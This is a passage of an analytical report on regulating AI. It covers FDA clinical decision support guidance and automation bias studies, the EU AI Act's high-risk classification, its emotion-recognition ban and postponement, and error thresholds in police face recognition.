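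The FDA also holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. It connects this to automation bias, which it says leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because no prompt appeared (errors of omission). The agency argues that this bias grows in an emergency because people cannot weigh other information.

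Accuracy is not one of the criteria. A program that predicted heart attacks perfectly an hour ahead would still be a device, since doctors would have no time to check it. Its accuracy would help the company's application for clearance but would not remove the need to apply. The health secretary can also bring excluded software back under regulation, after notice and public comment, if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

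### One heart-risk calculator on both sides of the line

The guidance includes two examples of software that differ only in the time period their predictions cover. Both predict a patient's risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. One predicts future events with no stated time limit, and the other predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA gives only its conclusions about these examples, but readers can infer the reasoning from how it interprets the criteria.

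| Criterion | Risk of future events | Risk in the next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Met: a test result, with no image or signal | Met |
| Medical information | Met | Met |
| Recommendations to a professional | A single output, which the FDA tolerates if everything else is in order | A single output, which the FDA does not tolerate here |
| Independent review | Met, if the developer explains the basis | Not met: too little time |
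| Result | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | A device under active oversight |

The FDA applies enforcement discretion to the calculator for future events, meaning that it has decided not to enforce rules that may apply. The agency does this if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets all four criteria. The 24-hour version does not qualify because it fails the independent-review criterion. A version that adds genetic data with no established relevance to the prediction does not qualify either.

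The FDA has not said where between these two examples a decision becomes time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that this question remains from the 2022 version. Other examples narrow the gap a little. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it treats software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements as a device. Developers still cannot tell how the FDA would classify a seven-day forecast.

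How far ahead a program predicts is also an imperfect measure of how long a doctor has to think. A ward doctor may have an hour to consider a 24-hour risk score, while a family doctor in a short appointment may glance at a ten-year score for a few seconds. The guidance is more lenient toward the family doctor's software, although that doctor may do less checking.

### What the FDA loosened in 2026

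The FDA published the previous version of this guidance in September 2022. The consultancy Innolitics transcribed it as *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), which contains the 2022 text despite its title. In that version, a time-critical use failed both the criterion on recommendations and the criterion on independent review. A risk score for a particular disease also counted as a specific output, so software that produced one was a device. The FDA explained that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options.

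The agency issued a new version on January 6, 2026. It introduced enforcement discretion for single recommendations and moved the discussion of time pressure and automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth.

Lawyers disagreed about how much this changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without FDA review. *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, on the legal news site JD Supra, argues that the FDA backed away from using automation bias and time pressure as factors, and so expanded the software doctors could use without it counting as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes significant updates but argues that much of the document reframes earlier positions. Covington concludes that the overall approach to time-critical software is unchanged.

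Covington is right about time pressure. Software has to meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so software that failed two of them in 2022 and fails one now is still a device. The 2022 guidance listed eleven programs that were devices at least partly because they supported time-critical decisions, including a sepsis alarm, a stroke triage tool and an insulin dose calculator. All eleven are still on the 2026 list. The National Law Review noticed that the January 6 version contained a leftover phrase under which time-critical use still failed the third criterion. The FDA deleted the phrase on January 29 and called this a minor correction.

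McDermott Will & Schulte are right about single recommendations, where the FDA gave real ground.

| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Score for risk of future cardiovascular events | Device | Device rules not enforced |
| Recommends one specific antibiotic | Device | Device rules not enforced |
| Matches a cancer patient to an approved drug, using the diagnosis and biopsy | Device | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
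| Flags possible opioid addiction from medical and prescription records | Device | No longer among the examples |
| Sepsis alarm | Device | Device |

The new leniency applies only when there is one clinically appropriate option, and the National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge that. One example allows software to offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But the software itself may be ruling out the alternatives. If it wrongly rules out a blood clot in the lung, it will show the doctor one confident diagnosis when a list would have been most useful.

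Moving time pressure to the fourth criterion may also have made it easier to defend legally. When the 2022 version came out, BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reported that Brad Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, objected that Congress had never written a test about time-critical decisions into the law. The four criteria don't mention time, but they do require that the software enable an independent review, and one can reasonably infer that a doctor with no time cannot carry one out. A time limit is much harder to infer from the words "supporting or providing recommendations".

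### Had the flaw shrunk?

The guidance offers no evidence that doctors had become better at resisting wrong advice. The 2022 and 2026 versions cite the same one source on automation bias, a 2004 conference paper by M.L. Cummings for the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The FDA dropped the warning about single answers without citing a study that contradicted it. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency said some updates were needed to "adapt to the times".

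The change can reasonably be defended even if automation bias has not shrunk. If only one antibiotic is suitable, a rule that pushes developers to list worse ones too makes the software less useful and could mislead a tired doctor. But this is a drawback of the old rule, and a regulator who accepts the argument should still want to know how often doctors will follow a single wrong answer.

The most relevant experiment is a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025). The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary references. Half the doctors saw the advice unaltered, while the other half saw advice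 with errors that the researchers had planted in three cases. Blinded graders then scored the doctors' reasoning.

Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, against 73.3% for those who received some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases where its advice was correct, it must have scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

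These doctors had about twelve minutes per case and were not in an emergency. They knew that language models make mistakes, and they did not have to read the advice. The FDA's rule assumes that a doctor with enough time and information will use independent judgement, but this trial suggests that many will not. The trial was small, though, and used written cases instead of patients. Everyone also had the same amount of time, so it cannot test the FDA's claim that urgency makes the bias worse.

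In a larger American experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI model's predictions helps clinicians. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A standard AI model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Highlighting areas of the X-ray to explain the biased model's predictions recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

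That casts some doubt on a legal test that depends on showing doctors the basis for a recommendation, but it isn't decisive, because a highlighted X-ray gives a doctor much less information than the plain-language account of data and validation that the FDA recommends. Developers should still have to show that their explanations help doctors catch errors. The guidance comes close to requiring this in its statement that some developers "may need to perform usability testing". A useful test would be to plant wrong recommendations and count how many of them doctors reject.

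Neither experiment shows that AI advice does more harm than good overall, because the researchers chose how often it was wrong. Suppose correct advice raises a doctor's accuracy by 3 points and wrong advice lowers it by 11. The tool helps on average if it is wrong in fewer than 3 out of 14 cases, or about 21%. A more accurate model could therefore be worth using even if doctors got no better at spotting its mistakes. But this average does not account for how serious the mistakes are, and doctors may become less watchful as errors become rare.

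Doctors can also rely on a model too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) randomised 50 American doctors to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who used only conventional resources, so the doctors with access to it evidently rejected or ignored a lot of good advice. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so ignoring them probably does more harm now. The fourth criterion protects doctors' independent judgement and makes no allowance for cases where that judgement is worse than the model's.

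### The sepsis model that few had checked

The best-known failure in this field involved a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and had little to do with trusting software too much. Epic, an electronic health records company, supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019.

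Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so about seven of every eight alerts were false alarms. Its area under the curve was 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of giving a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would have a 50% chance.

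A doctor on the ward could not have discovered the model's error rate from a single alert. One false alarm looks like bad luck, and a patient the model misses triggers no alert to question. Only a study of tens of thousands of hospital stays revealed the error rate, years after hospitals had started using the model. Independent review of individual recommendations is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how a system performs overall.

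The 2022 guidance listed software as a device if it analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raises an alarm. This lets the FDA ask for performance data before hospitals depend on a product. Wong's figures come from one old model at one institution and don't show how accurate current sepsis software is, but they are a good reason to ask for that data.

### Chatbots outside the rule

The law defines a device by its intended purpose. A company that sells software for diagnosing disease is selling a device, while a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot usually is not, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." (GenAI is generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.)

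Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter examined the resulting gap in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025). They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 instructions that included material from the FDA's guidance, then presented them with clinical scenarios, including emergencies. Both models readily gave the kind of specific, time-critical advice that would make a dedicated product count as a medical device, though the FDA had authorised neither for that purpose. The models are now old, but the gap would remain with a better chatbot, which would give more convincing advice under the same exemption.

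Patients can be less able than doctors to use such advice. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home, partly because they left out important details when describing the situation to the models.

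The current rule therefore treats similar advice very differently. A start-up that sells a symptom checker to patients is selling a device, because the exclusion covers only software for professionals. A general chatbot can give the same patient the same answer without FDA review. Covington notes that the January guidance contains nothing new about consumer-facing tools or about AI specifically. Other FDA policies do leave some low-risk patient software unregulated.

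### A proposal to test software like a doctor

On August 18, 2026, the FDA addressed generative AI directly in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not address whether the agency already has the legal authority for the ideas in it. Its main suggestions still depart substantially from the four criteria, because they concern what a product does and how well it does it.

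According to Innolitics, the paper would place each function of a product on a grid by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, through giving information that pushes someone towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though both are only information. Among software that acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

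According to the paper, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a specific recommendation any less directive. Advice to patients might count as more consequential than the same advice to doctors, because patients are less able to check it. The FDA would also assess whole conversations, since a chat can move from general information to directive advice.

A product's position on the grid would determine how much evidence the FDA expects. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the approach as competency-based, and Innolitics explains the comparison with how medicine assesses trainees. Because nobody can test a doctor on every case they might meet, examiners sample their knowledge and judgement, supervisors watch them work, and checks continue after they qualify. Similarly, no test can cover every possible input to a chatbot that accepts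 any question.

Testing would start with benchmarks in ten areas, chosen to suit the product. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including calculations such as drug doses. Two concern whether results stay consistent across rephrased questions and different groups of patients, and the last covers products that take actions. The tests would penalise recklessness but also excess caution, such as sending everyone to the emergency department or refusing reasonable questions. Automation bias appears under communication, so a developer might have to examine whether the way its product communicates encourages people to trust it too much.

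Some products would then need confirmation in more realistic conditions. The FDA lists five methods in rising order of rigour:

- running the product on past patient data
- running it alongside real care with its outputs hidden from staff
- having trained actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases
- a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be a randomised trial

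Bean and colleagues' results are a strong reason to take testing with actors seriously. A benchmark that gave case descriptions directly to the model would have produced the 94.9% figure but would not have revealed the failure with real users.

The FDA also asks what standard a product should meet when a question has no single right answer. Options include the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The choice matters because about half of practising clinicians are better than the median. A product that only matched the median could be a big improvement for a patient who would otherwise see nobody, but a step down for a patient at a leading hospital.

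### The argument over monitoring after sale

Most contentiously, the FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks in exchange for closer monitoring once it is in use. Developers might periodically rerun the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for changes in performance.

Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance and would benefit from an easier route, strongly supports relying less on studies before launch and more on monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before launch measures one version of a model in one population, when a small company has no revenue, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This argument is especially strong for products built on another company's language model, because the supplier may update the model without the device maker's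 involvement. The evidence from before launch would then no longer describe the current product.

Hospitals had years of real-world data on the sepsis model, yet its weak performance became widely known only after outside researchers analyzed it. Monitoring can replace evidence before launch only if someone independent reviews the results and can stop sales when they are bad. Patients are also exposed to any failure that monitoring discovers, whereas a hidden trial run would have found some of the same failures without affecting anyone's care.

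The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published *GenAI*, which describes competing advice on how to regulate the technology. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but calls for the FDA to refine them. The business federation warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, and it insists that the term "device" should not cover software that the law excludes.

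Under the Chamber's last point, the four criteria would still decide which software enters the system. Software that gives a doctor a reviewable recommendation, and time to consider it, would never face the competence tests, however poor its advice. That follows the law as Congress wrote it, but the trial in Pakistan is a reason to doubt that doctors with time to check will reliably catch the errors.

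## The EU AI Act: high-risk uses and the ban on emotion recognition at work and school

In US law, the regulation of medical software depends partly on whether a doctor can check its recommendations. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems primarily according to their purpose. Software for ranking job applicants is on its high-risk list, however well the software works. The Act also bans a few uses outright, including emotion recognition at work and in education. The official reasons for that ban begin with doubts about whether the technology works.

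### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is through product safety law. It applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, and EU laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to assess that product before sale. Toys and medical devices are examples.

The second route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses named within each area count. The list includes software that prices life or health insurance, for example, but not car insurance.

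A system on the Annex III list can still escape the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm. The company that develops it, which the Act calls the provider, must show that the system does one of four modest jobs:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- spotting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment
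- a preparatory task for one of the listed assessments

Software that files incoming CVs by job title could probably qualify for the exemption, but software that ranks applicants could not, because the exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate people. None of the four conditions concerns accuracy, so a provider can't get its ranking tool exempted by proving that it is fair and rarely wrong.

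The provider makes this judgement itself. It has to write down its reasons, give them to a national authority if asked, and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with worked examples by February 2, 2026. In May it was still consulting on a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the product route. Features that only assist the user, save time or improve performance no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

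### Accuracy duties without a number

The duties address flaws much more directly than the list does. The preamble to the amending law describes these duties as a response to bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their training and test data, keep documentation and logs, and write instructions for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

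Article 15 requires a high-risk system to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, but the Act sets no minimum level for any use. The provider must declare in the instructions the system's accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it.

A single declared accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a hiring tool correctly assesses 92% of applicants from the majority and 72% of applicants from a minority that makes up a tenth of the total. The provider could truthfully declare an overall accuracy of 90%. Article 13 also requires figures for particular groups, but only "when appropriate".

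A provider needs to know applicants' ethnicity or disabilities to find such a gap, but EU privacy law normally makes this data hard to collect. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions such as deleting it afterwards. The amending law usefully extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems.

Accuracy also means different things for different uses. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, although it never learns whether the people it turned down would have. An employer knows less, because it usually judges a hire by a manager's later ratings, which will reflect any prejudice the manager has. A hiring tool could predict those ratings very accurately and still be unfair.

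The Act relies on harmonised standards to fill in these details. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching duty. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies had published only one by October 21, 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. There is still no harmonised standard for measuring a hiring tool's accuracy or for how accurate it must be.

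Usually nobody outside the company checks its answer before sale, either. Among the Annex III uses, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems. Providers of hiring and credit tools, for example, assess their own compliance.

Article 14 also requires human oversight, particularly for risks that persist despite the other requirements. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. In the European Commission's text of the article, the provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

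This requirement is weak because being aware of the problem doesn't fix it. Even after training, the doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when ChatGPT's advice was flawed. A provider could plausibly satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs the overseers catch, which would show whether oversight works.

### Flaws or stakes?

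One can roughly judge how much the list depends on technical flaws by asking which uses would come off it if the systems became nearly perfect.

Biometric identification is the best candidate for a high-risk use restricted because of a technical flaw. Recital 54 refers to technical inaccuracies that can produce biased results, particularly by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. The high-risk list, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, leaves out systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. It therefore covers picking a person out of a crowd but not unlocking a phone with your face.

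The Act's reasons for classing hiring and credit tools as high-risk start with what people could lose. Recital 57 refers to people's career prospects and livelihoods, and recital 58 to their access to money, housing, electricity and telephone service. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an edition of the Act with an introductory note by Smuha, similarly describes hiring tools as posing risks primarily to fundamental rights.

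Both recitals then warn that these systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. This known flaw differs from a false match, where a face recognition system fails at its task by confusing two strangers. A hiring model that has learned from a company's past choices may be doing what its developers trained it to do, and as it gets better at reproducing those choices, it will repeat the company's past discrimination more faithfully. Greater accuracy of this kind would not be a reason to remove hiring from the list of high-risk uses.

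The European Commission also reasons mostly from stakes when it considers adding uses to the lists. Its first yearly review of them, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), covered cameras that detect traffic offences, a form of law enforcement AI that can make mistakes. The Commission saw no need to list these cameras, mainly because they usually lead to administrative penalties, which intrude less on people than criminal ones. It didn't give an error rate.

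So the Act mostly covers systems according to the stakes of their use, and sets their providers' duties according to the flaws. Regulators therefore don't have to keep measuring error rates to know who is covered, and a new release doesn't move a company in or out of the rules. But a company gets no relief for fixing the flaw, however thoroughly.

### The ban on emotion recognition

Article 5(1)(f) forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) gives the example of an interview tool that infers enthusiasm, confidence, stress or disengagement from candidates' expressions and tone of voice. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only in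 August 2026.

Recital 44 explains the ban by citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies. It lists three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability.

The recital's three terms match those in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a well-known review by psychologists, although the recital cites no study. Limited reliability means people who feel the same emotion often don't make the same face. An angry person may scowl, but may also smile, cry or show nothing. Lack of specificity means one face can go with several emotions, or with none, as when someone scowls in concentration. Limited generalisability means researchers haven't sufficiently documented the effects of culture and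 context, so a finding from one group may not hold for another.

Better face-reading technology would not solve the first two problems, because facial expressions don't reliably show what people feel. In an invented but plausible example, 20 of 1,000 employees are angry, and 30% of them scowl. So do 5% of the other employees, because they are thinking or the sun is in their eyes. A system that detected every scowl perfectly would flag 55 people, of whom 49 would not be angry, and it would miss 14 of the 20 who were.

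Systems that combine face, voice and context might do better, and so might the more inclusive systems wanted by some of the researchers Sharma cites. But an employer uses the tool on one person at a time, and a weak average link is poor evidence about an individual.

The ban's scope suggests that unreliability is not the only reason for it. The same technology is legal in most other places. A shop or a border agency may use it as a high-risk system under Annex III, and the amending law created a code for the assessment bodies that will inspect such systems. Even at work, the ban covers only systems that use biometric data, so a tool that infers an employee's mood from the wording of emails appears to fall outside it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban also seems to leave out systems that infer intentions, such as whether someone plans to resign.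 Recital 44 expresses concern about inferring both emotions and intentions, and there is no obvious reason to think that faces reveal intentions more reliably than emotions.

The exception for medical and safety reasons is also hard to explain by reliability alone. The European Commission's text of the recital gives therapeutic systems as an example, but a therapeutic purpose doesn't make a system better at telling whether an employee is distressed, and a mistake in therapy could do more harm. Some safety uses, like warning a lorry driver who is falling asleep, don't need the exception because recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion.

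The recital's second reason for the ban is the imbalance of power between an employer and a worker, or a school and a pupil. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* connects this imbalance to bias, discrimination and possible violations of workers' rights. An applicant who needs the job can't easily refuse the camera or dispute the score, whereas a patient in therapy usually wants the treatment to succeed and has a clinician who can ask how they feel. This difference is a reasonable defence of the medical exception, provided that someone has tested the particular system for the particular medical purpose.

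Better technology might therefore not justify lifting the ban. A system that could read feelings accurately would answer the scientific objection but strengthen the objection about power, since a manager who knows what staff feel has more power over them than one who guesses badly. The Act has no rule for which reason should prevail in that case.

### Widening the ban to migration

Several respondents to a 2025 European Commission consultation wanted a ban on emotion recognition in other sensitive settings, such as migration. In its May 2026 review, the Commission saw no immediate need for such a ban because it lacked empirical evidence that high-risk classification fails to protect people's rights. It marked the area for further consideration.

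The Commission is asking for evidence that the high-risk duties are insufficient, but no study can show that until someone has used emotion recognition on migrants under those duties. The duties had not started when the Commission wrote the review, and for Annex III they will not start until December 2027. In the meantime, the main protection specific to AI is a duty on deployers to tell people that the system is operating, which does little for an asylum seeker who is in no position to object.

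The scientific concerns in recital 44 apply at least as much at a border as in an office. If expressions vary across cultures, errors should be worst where the people being judged come from many cultures and an interviewer may already find their manner unfamiliar. The imbalance of power is also greater at a border. By the Act's own reasoning, the case for extending the ban to borders seems stronger than the case for the existing ban at work and school.

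### Who can change the lists

The Commission can change Annex III on its own initiative through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, whereas new bans require legislation. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

| Change | Who makes it | What they must show |
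|---|---|---|
| Add a use to Annex III | Commission | The use falls in one of the eight areas and its risk is at least equal to that of uses already listed |
| Remove a use from Annex III | Commission | The use no longer poses a high risk, and removal would not lower overall protection |
| Add a condition to the exemption | Commission | Concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk |
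| Delete a condition from the exemption | Commission, which must act if the evidence is there | Concrete and reliable evidence that this is needed to maintain protection |
| Exempt one system | Its provider | A written assessment that the system meets the exemption |
| Add or lift a ban | Parliament and Council | No fixed legal test |

The first row is based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*. The Commission has set itself two conditions for new bans. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under an existing ban, and other EU laws must not fully cover it. The Commission has published no equivalent conditions for lifting a ban.

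The removal test is the closest thing in the Act to a condition for lifting high-risk duties. Risk here combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, so better accuracy lowers risk by making harm less likely. But the test applies to a whole use, not to individual products. If the best credit-scoring systems became fair and accurate while cheap ones stayed bad, credit scoring would still be high-risk and every provider would keep its duties. That is probably right for the public, but it means good providers can't shed those duties until their worst competitors improve.

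*Article 112* of the Act requires the European Commission to review both lists every year. From August 2028, the Commission must also consider every four years whether Annex III needs new or wider areas. A review of the whole Act follows in August 2029. The Commission delivered the first yearly review on May 20, 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force.

For that review, the Commission used 547 consultation responses and 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that collects reports mainly from the news media. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed additional bans and around 20% wanted changes to Annex III, while most did not support removing anything. Some of the incidents involved emotion recognition at work. The incident data ended in May 2025, a year before publication, and the Commission acknowledged that short media summaries often gave too little detail to classify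 an incident properly.

News reports are a poor basis for removing a use from the high-risk list, because a report that a hiring tool harmed someone doesn't show how often such tools are right. The Commission would need error rates from many providers, measured in comparable ways, and it won't have those until the accuracy duties and the standards for them are in place.

The review found one clear gap in the existing bans, which did not cover AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The amending law added bans on both from December 2, 2026. The new bans cover systems built to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it.

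That second part is a response to misuse, but it depends on a flaw in the safeguard. Unlike the emotion recognition ban, it also has a condition for lifting it, since a provider whose image generator falls under the ban can sell it lawfully once the safeguards are good enough. According to the preamble, the safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. "Sufficiently" is vague, but the provider knows what kind of evidence to produce.

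### The postponement

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards to be ready by April 2025. The standards bodies missed both that deadline and the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on November 19, 2025, would instead delay the duties until the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were sufficiently available. For Annex III, the duties would start six months after that confirmation or on December 2, 2027, whichever came first.

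Lawmakers kept the delay but replaced the trigger with fixed dates. The Annex III duties now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028, which is 16 and 12 months later than originally planned. Parliament voted on June 16, 2026, and the Council adopted the law on June 29. The EU published it on July 24, and it took effect three days later, less than a week before the Annex III duties would have begun.

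For Annex III, the fixed date is the same as the latest date in the Commission's proposal. Companies gained certainty and lost nothing, because the duties can no longer start early even if the standards are ready early. The public also gained some protection. Under the proposal, the Commission would have decided when its own preparations were adequate, and companies would have had a reason to keep arguing that they were not.

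The official case for delay is that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, which would have raised costs and made the duties harder to apply effectively. This argument is serious because a small company told to reach "appropriate" accuracy, with no standard and no regulator to ask, can only guess, and 27 countries could judge those guesses differently. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports relief among banks, whose credit-scoring systems are on the high-risk list.

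Digital rights groups, including the European Digital Rights network, opposed the postponement because it leaves people exposed for longer to systems that lawmakers have already judged high-risk. The missing standards are a better reason to delay some duties than others. Providers can comply without following a standard, and they don't need one to tell an employer how they tested a hiring tool and what error rates they found. Lawmakers could have started the duty to disclose test results on time and delayed the rest. That would also have begun to produce the error rates the Commission needs for its reviews.

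In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the amendments are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only postponed the problem. Both sets of critics could agree on that point, since the duties are largely unchanged and will take effect later.

The dates had not changed again by late October 2026, and the first standard had just appeared. If the standards on accuracy and bias are still missing in late 2027, companies will probably make the same case for delay and cite the 2026 law as a precedent.

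The delay also lets more systems avoid the duties altogether. Under the amended Article 111, the duties don't apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly. A single unit is enough, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's law, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool by December 1, 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, but those for private employers and banks have no such deadline.

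This exemption gives providers an incentive to leave flawed tools alone. A provider that discovers its hiring tool is biased takes on every duty in the Act if it substantially redesigns the tool, and none if it leaves the tool as it is. Discrimination and privacy law apply either way. But an applicant rejected in 2031 may have been assessed by a tool from 2027 whose maker never had to declare how often it is wrong.

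## Police face recognition: error rates, bans and accuracy thresholds

Police forces have used face recognition for years, even though it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. In response, in the United States, San Francisco banned police use, Virginia set a minimum accuracy, and a legal settlement in Detroit limits what officers may do with a match. In Britain, police chiefs tightened the settings of their system in 2024 and reversed the change a month later.

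### How a face search works

An investigator starts with a probe image, a photo of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera. The software compares the face with every image in a database, often arrest photos, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then lists the images with the highest scores as candidates. The operator can set a threshold, the minimum score an image needs to appear on the list.

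No threshold separates true matches from false ones perfectly, because two photos of one person in different light can look less alike than photos of two strangers. A higher threshold removes false matches but also some correct ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off for the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 images.

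| Threshold | Person is in the database: software finds them | Person is not in the database: software still lists someone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The last column gives the false positive rate per search. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but it would also have listed somebody in every search for a person who wasn't in the database. A detective with a week to check fifty candidates in a murder case might reasonably accept a low threshold, but an officer who will stop someone in the street because of a single result needs a high one.

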